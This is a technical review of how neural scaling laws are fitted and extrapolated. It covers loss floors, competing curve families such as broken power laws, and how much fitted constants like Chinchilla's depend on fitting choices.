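# Fitting and extrapolating neural scaling laws: functional forms, broken power laws and the reliability of forecasts

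## What does a scaling law claim, and why does the loss floor matter?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its number of parameters (N), the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data (D), or the computation used to train it (C), measured in floating-point operations. For ordinary language models, C is about 6ND. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how well a larger model will perform. The accuracy of this prediction matters because a developer can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

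The usual measure of a language model's performance is its cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows, and the model's loss is the average over many positions, measured in nats. The loss at a position is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, 2.30 nats if it gave 1/10, and zero if it gave 1.

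The simplest scaling law is a power law, y = b·x^(-c), where y is the loss, x is N, D or C, and the constant c is called the exponent. Under this law, multiplying x by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion, however large x already is. Taking logarithms gives log y = log b − c·log x, so the law is a straight line with slope −c on a chart with two logarithmic axes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports an exponent of 0.076 for model size. With that exponent, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(-0.076), or about 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

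Fitting a scaling law means choosing the constants so that the curve passes as close as possible to the observed runs. Extrapolating means evaluating the fitted curve at a value of x beyond all of them. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, gave labels to the competing curves, of which two matter here (they write the exponent as a negative number; below it is positive):

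- M1: y = b·x^(-c)
- M2: y = a + b·x^(-c)

The extra constant a in M2 is the floor, or irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as x grows without limit. The rest is the reducible loss, which more scale can still remove.

### From a pure power law to a law with a floor

Scaling laws are older than large language models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) cites Cortes and colleagues (early 1990s) and Hestness and colleagues (2017) as forerunners, and *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) adds Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019). Kaplan and colleagues made the subject central to language modelling. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and used M1 throughout, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. They saw no bend at the upper end of their range, though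 they acknowledged that the curve must flatten at some point. Under M1, loss falls towards zero, which would mean predicting every next token with certainty, and ordinary text does not allow that.

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted M2, which adds the missing constant, to models of images, video and mathematical problems. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, introduced the terms irreducible and reducible loss. They kept M1 for language. Even the results of GPT-3, then the largest language model they had data for, did not yield a meaningful estimate of the floor.

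Hoffmann and colleagues then put both resources into one formula, fitted to more than 400 language models:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. With unlimited data, the last term vanishes and the formula becomes M2 in N, with floor E. Holding D at a finite value also gives M2 in N, but the floor rises to E + B/D^β because adding parameters can't make up for the missing data. Choosing N and D to minimize loss at each compute budget C gives M2 in C. If C = 6ND, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the two penalties stay in a fixed ratio as they shrink with a growing budget. The lowest attainable loss is then E + K·C^(-γ), where K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α+β). The floor in a published fit may therefore be E itself or E plus the penalty from a limited resource, depending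 on what the experimenters held fixed.

### What the floor stands for

In the standard interpretation, which comes from information theory, E is the entropy of the text and the reducible loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that the expected cross-entropy loss equals the conditional entropy of the data plus this divergence. The entropy is the unpredictability of the next token given the preceding text. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A perfect predictor of a fair coin therefore still has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss, all of it entropy.

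The identity is exact, but equating its two parts with the two parts of a fitted curve requires assuming, as Henighan and colleagues explicitly do, that an infinitely large transformer (the standard architecture of language models) could reproduce the data distribution exactly given unlimited data. Their image results make this plausible in at least one domain. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the floor was 3.12 nats per token in the fit against model size and 3.13 in the fit against compute. With 192 tokens in each image, this is about 600 nats per image, and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The two fits agreed less well in other domains. On mathematical problems they gave 0.28 and 0.14, perhaps partly because of a training setting called weight decay.

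Further scaling can still be useful when the loss is close to the floor. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify pictures, the classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even at sizes where the generative loss had nearly levelled off. The models apparently learned much of what helps them recognise objects while removing the last small part of the reducible loss.

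A loss floor fitted to text need not be the entropy of anything in particular, for several reasons. One is the context window, the stretch of preceding text available to the model. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), a successfully trained model's loss converges to the entropy rate of the data over that window. Conditioning on more text can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged, so a longer window should mean a lower floor. Barkeshli and colleagues deny that natural language has an intrinsically defined entropy at all, because there is no true generating process from which to compute it. Their estimates for a single corpus of educational web pages were about 3.18 nats per token from small models with a 50-token window and 2.80 from small models with a 100-token window, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

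A fitted scaling law can need a nonzero loss floor even when theory predicts a floor of zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that re-express a language model's internal activations through a small number of active features. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected a floor of zero, but the fit was substantially worse without a floor term. The paper suggests that part of the activations has little structure, so the error on that part falls very slowly as the autoencoder grows. On pure random noise the exponent was 0.04, against roughly 0.26 on real activations. A loss component with an exponent of 0.04 shrinks by only 9% for each tenfold increase in size, and over the range of a typical experiment a fitting routine could hardly distinguish it from a constant.

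The loss floor of a language model is itself an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, while the best loss a reference model achieved under the same settings is 0.638. The paper also repeats its calculation with the higher figure, which is a sensible check because nobody has observed the floor.

### A worked example

A numerical example shows the practical harm of leaving out the floor. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the data of Hoffmann and colleagues. With the refitted constants and unlimited training data, the loss is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478. The last column of the table gives a pure power law drawn through the points on this curve at 10^8 and 10^10 parameters.

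| Parameters | Loss with floor | Reducible loss | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| 10^9 | 2.17 | 0.36 | 2.27 |
| 10^10 | 1.98 | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| 10^11 | 1.89 | 0.07 | 1.72 |
| 10^12 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.50 |

The reducible loss falls by the same factor from each row to the next, as a power law should, but the total loss falls by a smaller factor each time. Its slope on logarithmic axes is 0.080 between the first and second rows, 0.041 between the second and third, and 0.020 between 10^10 and 10^11, although the exponent is 0.348 throughout. This happens because the local slope of the total loss equals the exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, and that share shrinks as the model grows.

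The pure power law has a slope of 0.060, about a sixth of the true exponent. It fits reasonably well between its two anchor points, with an error of 0.10 nats at 10^9 parameters. Its predicted loss falls below the floor at about 4×10^10 parameters, and at 10^12 it is 1.50, where the true value is 1.85. Omitting the floor therefore makes the fitted exponent far too small, which understates how effectively scale removes the reducible loss, yet it also makes the forecast for very large models far too optimistic.

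Subtracting a guessed floor and drawing a straight line through the remainder still depends on estimating the floor accurately. At 10^11 parameters the reducible loss is 0.07 nats, so an error of 0.05 in the floor would change it by more than two thirds. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that the straight line needs an extremely accurate floor, and that fitting the whole curve first is usually the only way to get one.

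### Evidence from trained models

Real training runs behave much as the example suggests. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size, with and without a floor, for six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models of different sizes. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold. They expect the same to hold for the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language. If so, the very small exponents in the early literature are partly a result of leaving out the floor.

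Some of the improvement in fit was inevitable, because M1 is M2 with the floor set at zero, so M2 can always match the same points at least as well. Six points are also few for a curve with three constants. Barkeshli and colleagues also compared M2 with an exponential decay towards a floor, a + b·e^(-cx), which has the same number of constants. For this comparison they used their own small transformers, trained on web text and on artificial sequences, rather than Pythia. Against data size, the squared error of the power law was 50 to 100 times smaller than that of the exponential. Against model size, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. This is good evidence about the shape of the decay within the range of the experiments, but it doesn't test forecasting, because both curves were fitted to all the points.

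Zhao and Ren did test forecasting, by fitting curves to the five smallest Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and predicting the loss of the three largest (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion). They measured loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the floor here is the floor for that test, not for the training text. The power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of training. Across the three largest models, the mean percentage error was 21.98% without a floor and 5.89% with one. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on a deduplicated version of the data, adding a floor reduced the error from 22.13% to 10.22%.

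A curve with five terms fitted the five small models of the first set more closely than the curve with a floor (2.1% error compared with 2.7%), but it missed the large models by 33.4%, so the floor's gain did not come merely from adding a constant. Over so narrow a range of sizes, the additional terms are almost interchangeable and end up fitting noise. The floor helps because the curve actually bends towards a limit. Even so, the error of 10% on the second set shows that five small models determine the floor only loosely.

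How much that looseness matters depends on the question. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs for models that handle both images and text. One processes images with a separately pretrained network, the visual encoder, and the other feeds pieces of the image straight into the language model. The paper fitted the best loss at a given compute budget C as E + K·C^(-γ) for each design, and required both to share the same floor, E, because they face the same data and prediction task. On image-and-text data, the exponent γ was 0.378 without the encoder and 0.300 with it. The encoder-free design had higher loss at small budgets but improved faster, and the fitted curves cross at about 6×10^21 floating-point operations, roughly six times the largest budget in the fit.

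Chen and colleagues also replaced the fitted floor with values from 0.05 to 1.45 times as large, refitting the other constants each time. With the floor close to zero, the exponent of the encoder-based design fell from 0.300 to 0.144, again about a factor of two. The encoder-free design had the larger exponent on image-and-text data at every assumed floor, but the forecast of when it would catch up was more sensitive to the floor. Changing the floor by only 10% in either direction gave predicted crossing points between 4.8×10^21 and 9.0×10^21 operations.

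All of this depends on the two designs having the same loss floor, which Chen and colleagues call a structural assumption. It holds only if both designs can eventually eliminate all error caused by their architecture. The data could not reliably show whether the two designs' floors differ. With six points per design over a roughly tenfold range of compute, a higher floor and a steeper slope fit almost as well as a lower floor and a gentler slope.

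## Which curve should be fitted: a power law, a curve with a plateau, or a broken power law?

The trade-off between floor and exponent that Chen and colleagues found when fitting six points also appears on much longer curves. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image-recognition model, with 110 million parameters on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. They tracked its error rate on ImageNet, a public recognition test, after showing it ten labelled pictures of each class. They then fitted M2, the power law with a floor, to the results from the first 500 million training examples. They fixed the exponent at five values from about 0.24 to 0.40 and fitted the other two constants each time. The five curves nearly coincided over the observed points. An exponent of 0.24 gave the closest fit, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for one to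 two billion examples.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a scaling law by its extrapolation error, which is its error on runs larger than any used in the fit. They measure this as the root mean square difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed values, so an error of 0.01 is roughly 1%.

The rule is easier to apply to types of curve than to individual exponents. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could prefer an exponent of 0.40 only because they had already trained past a billion examples. A developer about to train its largest model has no runs at the scale it wants to predict. It can fit the curve without its largest existing runs and test the predictions against them, or choose a type of curve that has extrapolated well on other people's finished runs.

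### Curves with a plateau

M2 assumes that performance follows a power law from the smallest run onwards. On many tasks, however, small models do no better than guessing, and performance then improves quickly with scale before settling into a power law. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reproduced this pattern in an artificial classification problem where they flipped 20% of the labels at random, so the lowest achievable error rate was 0.2. M2 extrapolated accurately only after they discarded all points from before the power-law stage.

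One alternative, M3, comes from work on machine translation:

M3: y = b·(1/x + d)^c

For small x this is a pure power law, and for large x it levels off at b·d^c. It therefore has a floor but no plateau at the start. (The BNSL paper discussed below describes M3 as a + b·(x + d)^(-c), which does flatten at small x, although the M3 results it prints came from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues.)

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed M4 to meet three requirements. The curve should be S-shaped, it should approach a power law with a floor as x grows, and it should include M2 as a special case. A weighted average of the random-guessing level y₀ and the floor a gives the S-shape:

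y = (γ·y₀ + a)/(1 + γ)

Here γ is a function of x that is very large for small x, which puts y near y₀, and falls to zero as x grows, which takes y to a. Setting γ = b·x^(-c) produces the power law at large x, where y − a is approximately (y₀ − a)·b·x^(-c). Rearranging gives (y − a)/(y₀ − y) = b·x^(-c). The last step adds an adjustable exponent α to the denominator:

M4: (y − a)/(y₀ − y)^α = b·x^(-c)

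With α = 0, the denominator equals 1 and the formula is M2. A positive α lets the curve bend away from the power law at small x, so the fitting routine can use early points that would distort an M2 fit.

To compare the four curves, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assembled 92 learning curves: 72 from image classification, five from translation, five from language modelling and ten from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks. M4 extrapolated best on more than 70% of the image tasks. M3 did equally well on BIG-Bench, and M2 was close behind on language modelling.

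A serious limitation of the benchmark is that it tests only short extrapolations. For each curve, it fits the points up to half the largest x and tests on the rest, so no prediction reaches further than twice the largest fitted scale. For translation, the only test point is at 512 million sentence pairs, after fitting up to 256 million. Success on it is therefore weak evidence about a forecast over a factor of 100.

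### Broken power laws

All four curves move in only one direction. The slopes of M1, M2 and M3 never change sign, and M4 assigns exactly one x to each y, which would be impossible if the curve fell and then rose through the same values. They therefore can't reproduce the reversals seen in some real curves, such as double descent, where test performance temporarily gets worse as the model grows and then improves again.

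Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve that can reverse, borrowing a formula common in astrophysics. Their broken neural scaling law (BNSL) joins several power laws smoothly:

y = a + b·x^(-c₀) · Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(-cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol Π is the product of one factor for each break, from i = 1 to n. As in M2, a is the limit for large x and b sets the height of the curve. The constant c₀ is the exponent of the first segment, dᵢ is the value of x at which break i occurs, and cᵢ is how much that break adds to the exponent. A smaller fᵢ makes the break sharper. With n = 0, the formula is M2.

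Each factor is close to 1 well below its break, because x/dᵢ is small. Well above the break, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible and the factor becomes (x/dᵢ)^(-cᵢ). The exponent is therefore c₀ + c₁ after the first break, c₀ + c₁ + c₂ after the second, and so on. The curve rises where this sum is negative. Two breaks are enough to produce a fall, a rise and another fall, and Caballero and colleagues used such a curve for the double descent of translation models.

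To choose the number of breaks, they suggest holding out the largest few points available for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeping the number that best predicts the held-out points. The same procedure can show whether to discard the smallest runs, which may be useless if a sharp break separates them from the larger runs.

No such procedure can find a break that has had no detectable effect on the data. For example, a curve with one break and parameters a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.3, d₁ = 10^4 and f₁ = 0.1 has an exponent that changes from 0.1 to 0.4 around x = 10^4.

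| x | Curve with one break | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 10^3 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 10^4 | 0.390 | 0.398 |
| 10^5 | 0.158 | 0.316 |
| 10^6 | 0.063 | 0.251 |

At x = 10^3 the two columns differ by a few parts in a trillion, far less than the random variation between training runs. A researcher with points only up to 10^3 would fit a perfect straight line on logarithmic axes and predict 0.25 at 10^6, four times the true value. With a smoother break (f₁ = 1), the curve would already be 2.8% below the power law at 10^3, which would give the researcher some warning.

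### Does the extra flexibility help?

On the benchmark of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, BNSL extrapolated best on 69.44% of the image tasks, compared with 13.89% for M4. It was best on 75% of the 20 language tasks, and no other curve was best on more than 10%. Some gains were large. For one residual network (an older type of image model) tested on ImageNet with ten examples per class, the extrapolation error was 0.127 for the pure power law, 0.031 for M4 and 0.007 for BNSL.

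BNSL did much less well on Caltech101, a smaller image dataset. At least one other curve beat it on nine of the 18 Caltech101 tasks, and M3 tied with it on one more. In one case BNSL's error was 0.193, while that of the pure power law, which has two constants, was 0.083.

For language model loss, the choice among curves with a floor hardly mattered over this range. Across five model sizes, the errors were 0.04% to 0.10% for BNSL and 0.03% to 0.17% for M2, and BNSL was best at three of the five sizes. The pure power law was worse, with errors of 0.6% to 1.7%.

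One objection to BNSL is that it can fit anything, since it has six constants with one break and nine with two, while M2 has three. Caballero and colleagues accept that, with enough segments, BNSL can match any smooth function of one variable. They reply that the comparison uses points outside the fit, and that a scaling curve usually needs few breaks. This is a fair answer on overfitting, because a curve that had only fitted noise should extrapolate badly. But the share of tasks on which a curve comes first doesn't show how large its errors are on the others.

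In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) refitted all five functional forms to the benchmark and to other collections, including 192 curves from ColPret, a large archive of language-model training runs, and 16 examples of double descent. The table gives the mean extrapolation errors, with their own method in the last row.

| Method | Images (72 curves) | Language (44) | ColPret (192) | Double descent (16) |
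|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.1046 | 0.0593 | 0.0732 | 0.1140 |
| M2 | 0.0823 | 0.0367 | 0.0545 | 0.1140 |
| M3 | 0.0615 | 0.0367 | 0.0837 | 0.1333 |
| M4 | 0.0415 | 0.0249 | 0.0410 | 0.0910 |
| BNSL | 0.0406 | 0.0223 | 0.0998 | 0.0468 |
| Bayesian network | 0.0280 | 0.0194 | 0.0271 | 0.0335 |

(The ColPret figure for M2 leaves out a few failed fits.) On images, BNSL's lead over M4 almost disappears because a few large errors offset many successes. On ColPret, BNSL has the largest error of any curve, more than twice that of M4. Its advantage is large only on double descent, which the simpler curves cannot represent.

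Part of the disagreement between the two papers comes from differences in fitting. For the five language-model curves, Lee and colleagues obtained a mean BNSL error of 0.0016, while the mean of the errors published by Caballero and colleagues is 0.0007. The number of observations also matters. Caballero and colleagues successfully extrapolated some of GPT-3's task scores from seven model sizes, but report that many other tasks were so noisy that they would need considerably more observations.

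### Predicting a range instead of a single curve

A single fitted curve also does not show how uncertain it is. Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch may mean that a model has reached its floor or that it has yet to start improving. In cases of double descent, if the observed points end on a rising segment, the fitted BNSL curve keeps rising indefinitely, although real curves of this kind usually come down again.

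Their alternative is a Bayesian method, which starts with assumptions about which curves are plausible and updates them using the data. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves by joining pieces of M3 and M4 with up to three breaks, and gave some curves a rising section in the middle. They then trained a transformer to take the early points of a curve and output a probability distribution for the later ones. The network can extrapolate a new curve without anyone fitting constants or choosing the number of breaks.

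It had the lowest mean error on all four collections, though not on every kind of curve within them. On language-model loss, its error was 0.0013, compared with 0.0009 for M4. Lee and colleagues suspect that these curves are so simple that allowing for a reversal only makes the network's predictions less accurate.

The uncertainty ranges also assume that the present trend continues. In every artificial curve that falls throughout, the points given to the network extend into the final segment, so the network never gets a falling curve that breaks after the last of those points. Lee and colleagues imposed this restriction because almost anything could follow an unseen break, and allowing for one would make the ranges too wide to be useful.

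### Two power laws added together

Some recent work on language models uses a simpler form of broken power law. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, compared five optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. They fitted loss against compute as

L = a + b·C^(-c) + e·C^(-f)

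This is a BNSL with one very gradual break. Factoring out b·C^(-c) leaves 1 plus a power of C, which is the BNSL factor with its sharpness tied to the change in slope.

They added a second term because the exponent of a single power law depended on the upper bound they set on the floor. With a bound of 0.11, the exponent for AdamW, the standard optimizer, was 0.048. When they raised the bound to 95% of the lowest observed loss, the fitted floor rose to 1.05 and the exponent to 0.074. The two-term fit gave exponents of 0.211 and 0.030 and a floor of 0.106, and it reduced the unexplained share of the variance from 0.29% to 0.004%.

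The second term doesn't settle where the floor is. Its exponent is only 0.030, so it falls very slowly and largely replaces the constant used before. The case for two terms also depends on how compute is counted. The figures above include the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the vectors that the model processes and make up a larger share of small models. When Ferbach and colleagues left these parameters out, a single power law with a floor fitted as well as the two-term curve, and each left about 0.02% of the variance unexplained. Some of the apparent break therefore comes from including the embedding parameters. These comparisons measure fit, so they don't show which curve would forecast better.

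### Curves in two or more variables

The choice of curve arises again when model size and data vary together. In the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one, because N doesn't appear in the data term, B/D^β. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models and found that the benefit does vary with model size. Their formula, called Farseer, is

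L = exp(a₃·N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂·N^β + b₂) · D^(-exp(a₁·N^α + b₁))

For any fixed N, this law has the form M2 in D, but its floor, coefficient and exponent all change with N. On runs outside the fitted range, its average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive law. For the largest model, with 25.1 billion parameters, its error was 0.47%.

Farseer needs nine constants. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, obtained a similar interaction by adding one constant to the additive law:

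L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the additive law. When k is below 1, increasing N and D together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the paper's two main data sets, one of which was Farseer's.

For their most practical test, Videau and colleagues sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups, each with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute. Skaling's average error on these 112 runs was 0.60%, compared with 0.80% for Farseer and 2.34% for the additive law. Separate one-variable M2 curves for each group had an average error of 0.99%. These curves were slightly more accurate than Skaling near the compute-optimal ratio, so a developer who always trains at that ratio gains little from the two-variable law.

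Skaling's advantage over the additive law is sometimes small. On seven still larger Farseer runs, its error was 2.31%, compared with 2.46% for the additive law. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the two laws were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues also found that changes in k and in the fitted floor can offset each other. On the Farseer data, the fitted floor dropped from 0.45 under the additive law to 0.03 under Skaling. They don't interpret this as evidence that the true floor is near zero. They also acknowledge that the Farseer law may have done worse in their tests partly because its nine constants are difficult to fit.

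These choices affect how a developer would divide its compute budget between model size and training data. Li and colleagues concluded from Farseer that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. Videau and colleagues, using the Farseer runs, found that it falls, both in the Skaling fit and in estimates taken directly from the data without a scaling law. On their own training runs, the Skaling fit implied a rise. So the direction of this trend can remain in dispute even when a law predicts loss to within 1%.

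*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends BNSL to several variables. On logarithmic axes, its basic formula consists of flat planes joined by smooth breaks, and the position of a break in one variable can depend on the others. Added terms account for bottlenecks, such as too little data for the model's size, and for the damage done by overfitting or a badly chosen learning rate. This lets the formula cover scarce data, where a model sees the same text repeatedly and more training can eventually make it worse. On language-model runs that varied parameters, tokens processed and distinct tokens available, its extrapolation error was 0.008, compared with 0.062 for an earlier formula designed for repeated data.

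The unified formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, while the additive law and its repeated-data extension were best on none. The paper also provides better evidence against the objection that the formula extrapolates best only because it is flexible. It tests three reduced versions of the formula, each of which can approximate any positive continuous function if it has enough breaks. The simplest, a direct extension of BNSL to several variables, extrapolated best on only two image tasks and no language tasks. Since all the versions are equally flexible in principle, the full formula's advantage must come largely from how it combines its terms. However, it could extrapolate past a break only when some of the fitted points were close to that break.

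## How much do the fitted numbers depend on the fitting procedure?

Researchers who fit the same curve can still get different constants, because they also have to decide how to measure the mismatch between the curve and the runs, how to search for the best constants, which runs to include, and how to count parameters and compute. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling trends. Forty-five of them fit a power law, but most papers omit details needed to reproduce the fit. The effect of these decisions is easiest to see when the curve stays the same, and most of the evidence concerns the additive law, L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

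### Fitting all five constants at once

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between parameters and tokens. In Approach 1 they took the lowest loss at each compute budget from a large set of training curves. In Approach 2 they fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. In Approach 3, now the standard way to fit the additive law, they estimated all five constants together.

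Approach 3 starts from a trial set of constants, which gives a predicted loss for every run. The residual is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss, so a residual of 0.01 means the prediction is about 1% too high. The Huber loss assigns each residual r a penalty of r²/2 if |r| is at most δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if it is larger. The fitting loss is the sum of these penalties. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, so errors above about 0.1% count roughly in proportion to their size instead of their square. This stops a few unusual runs from dominating the fit.

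The remaining task is to find the constants that minimize the fitting loss. A search can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the search from 4,500 starting points, a grid of five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B. They used L-BFGS, an algorithm that lowers the loss step by step using its slope and an estimate of its curvature, and kept the best result.

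The constants determine how to divide a compute budget. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law gives

L = E + A·N^(-α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the lowest loss the derivative with respect to N is zero, so

αA·N^(-α-1) = βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β-1)

Solving for N gives the compute-optimal model size:

N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

So N* grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and D* = C/(6N*) grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The allocation exponent is β/(α+β). When this exponent is 0.5, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The floor E drops out of the derivation, but a wrong value of E still distorts the other four constants during fitting.

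### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann and colleagues obtained allocation exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 from the three approaches. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. The third exponent, though close to the other two, implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of that size.

Besiroglu and colleagues investigated the discrepancy by recovering the original runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They dropped five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the law to the other 240 runs.

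| Constant | Original | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Allocation exponent | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the difference between the exponents changes the growth in optimal model size by a factor of 1000^0.059, or about 1.5. The refitted law implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which agrees with Approaches 1 and 2.

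The original error arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it makes all the values smaller. The stopping rule of the search algorithm depended on the scale of those values, so the algorithm stopped before reaching the minimum. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit, but the unrounded constants still fitted significantly worse than the new ones.

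Early stopping also explains the implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping: they refitted the law to many random resamples of the runs and measured how much the estimates varied. Because the search barely moved from its starting point each time, the estimates hardly varied, and the interval for the allocation exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require some 600,000 training runs.

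Even when the search runs to completion, the result depends on which runs are included and how error is measured. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, β rose to 0.452 and B to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. These constants imply an allocation exponent of 0.57, although the paper's table gives 0.512. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted 217 of the recovered runs and obtained 0.567 when they minimized squared errors in the loss, and 0.557 when they used its logarithm. Estimates of the exponent from essentially the same experiments therefore range from 0.45 to 0.57.

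The practical recommendation is more stable than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbs the original analysis in several ways and confirms its guidance on dividing compute. The constants matter more to people who use the formula for other purposes. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that researchers had already used the faulty values to weigh training costs against the cost of running a model, and that the writer of a popular blog post had used them to illustrate how data for training larger models might be running out. At 10^26 operations or more, even the refitted law is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

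### Parabolas at fixed compute

Approach 2 avoids the difficult search. Researchers choose several compute budgets, train models of different sizes at each one and plot the loss against log N. Small models have too little capacity and large ones are trained on too few tokens, so the loss is lowest at an intermediate size. The minimum of a parabola fitted to the points at each budget gives an estimate of N*, and the slope of a straight line fitted to log N* against log C gives the allocation exponent. DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek have used this method.

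The valley isn't exactly a parabola, however. If N = N*·e^w, the additive law becomes

L = E + P·e^(-αw) + Q·e^(βw)

where P and Q are the parameter and data penalties at the optimum, and αP = βQ. When α = β, the valley is symmetric and the parabola finds its lowest point. When the exponents differ, one side is steeper than the other, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola moves away from the true optimum. More or better data can't fix this, because the error is there even without any noise.

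P and Q stay in the same ratio at every budget, so the parabola misplaces N* by a constant factor. The estimated allocation exponent is therefore correct, but the coefficient is wrong. Czech and colleagues measured the effect on noise-free data generated from the additive law. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and model sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the optimum, the predicted number of tokens at 10^24 operations was 5.1% too low. With one exponent three times the other, it was 23% too low. Sampling only model sizes from half to twice the optimum reduced these errors to 0.3% and 1.7%.

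A narrow range is also risky because nobody knows the optimum in advance. If the sampled sizes are centred on the wrong value, the parabola is biased even when α = β, and a narrower range increases the bias. If the centre drifts away from the optimum as the budget grows, the allocation exponent is wrong too.

To estimate the cost in practice, Czech and colleagues recovered the data points from Meta's published chart for Llama 3, a family of openly released language models. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8×10^25 operations, Approach 2 gave about 60% more tokens than Approach 3. If Approach 3 is right, following Approach 2 would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is much smaller than the error in tokens because the loss changes slowly near its minimum.

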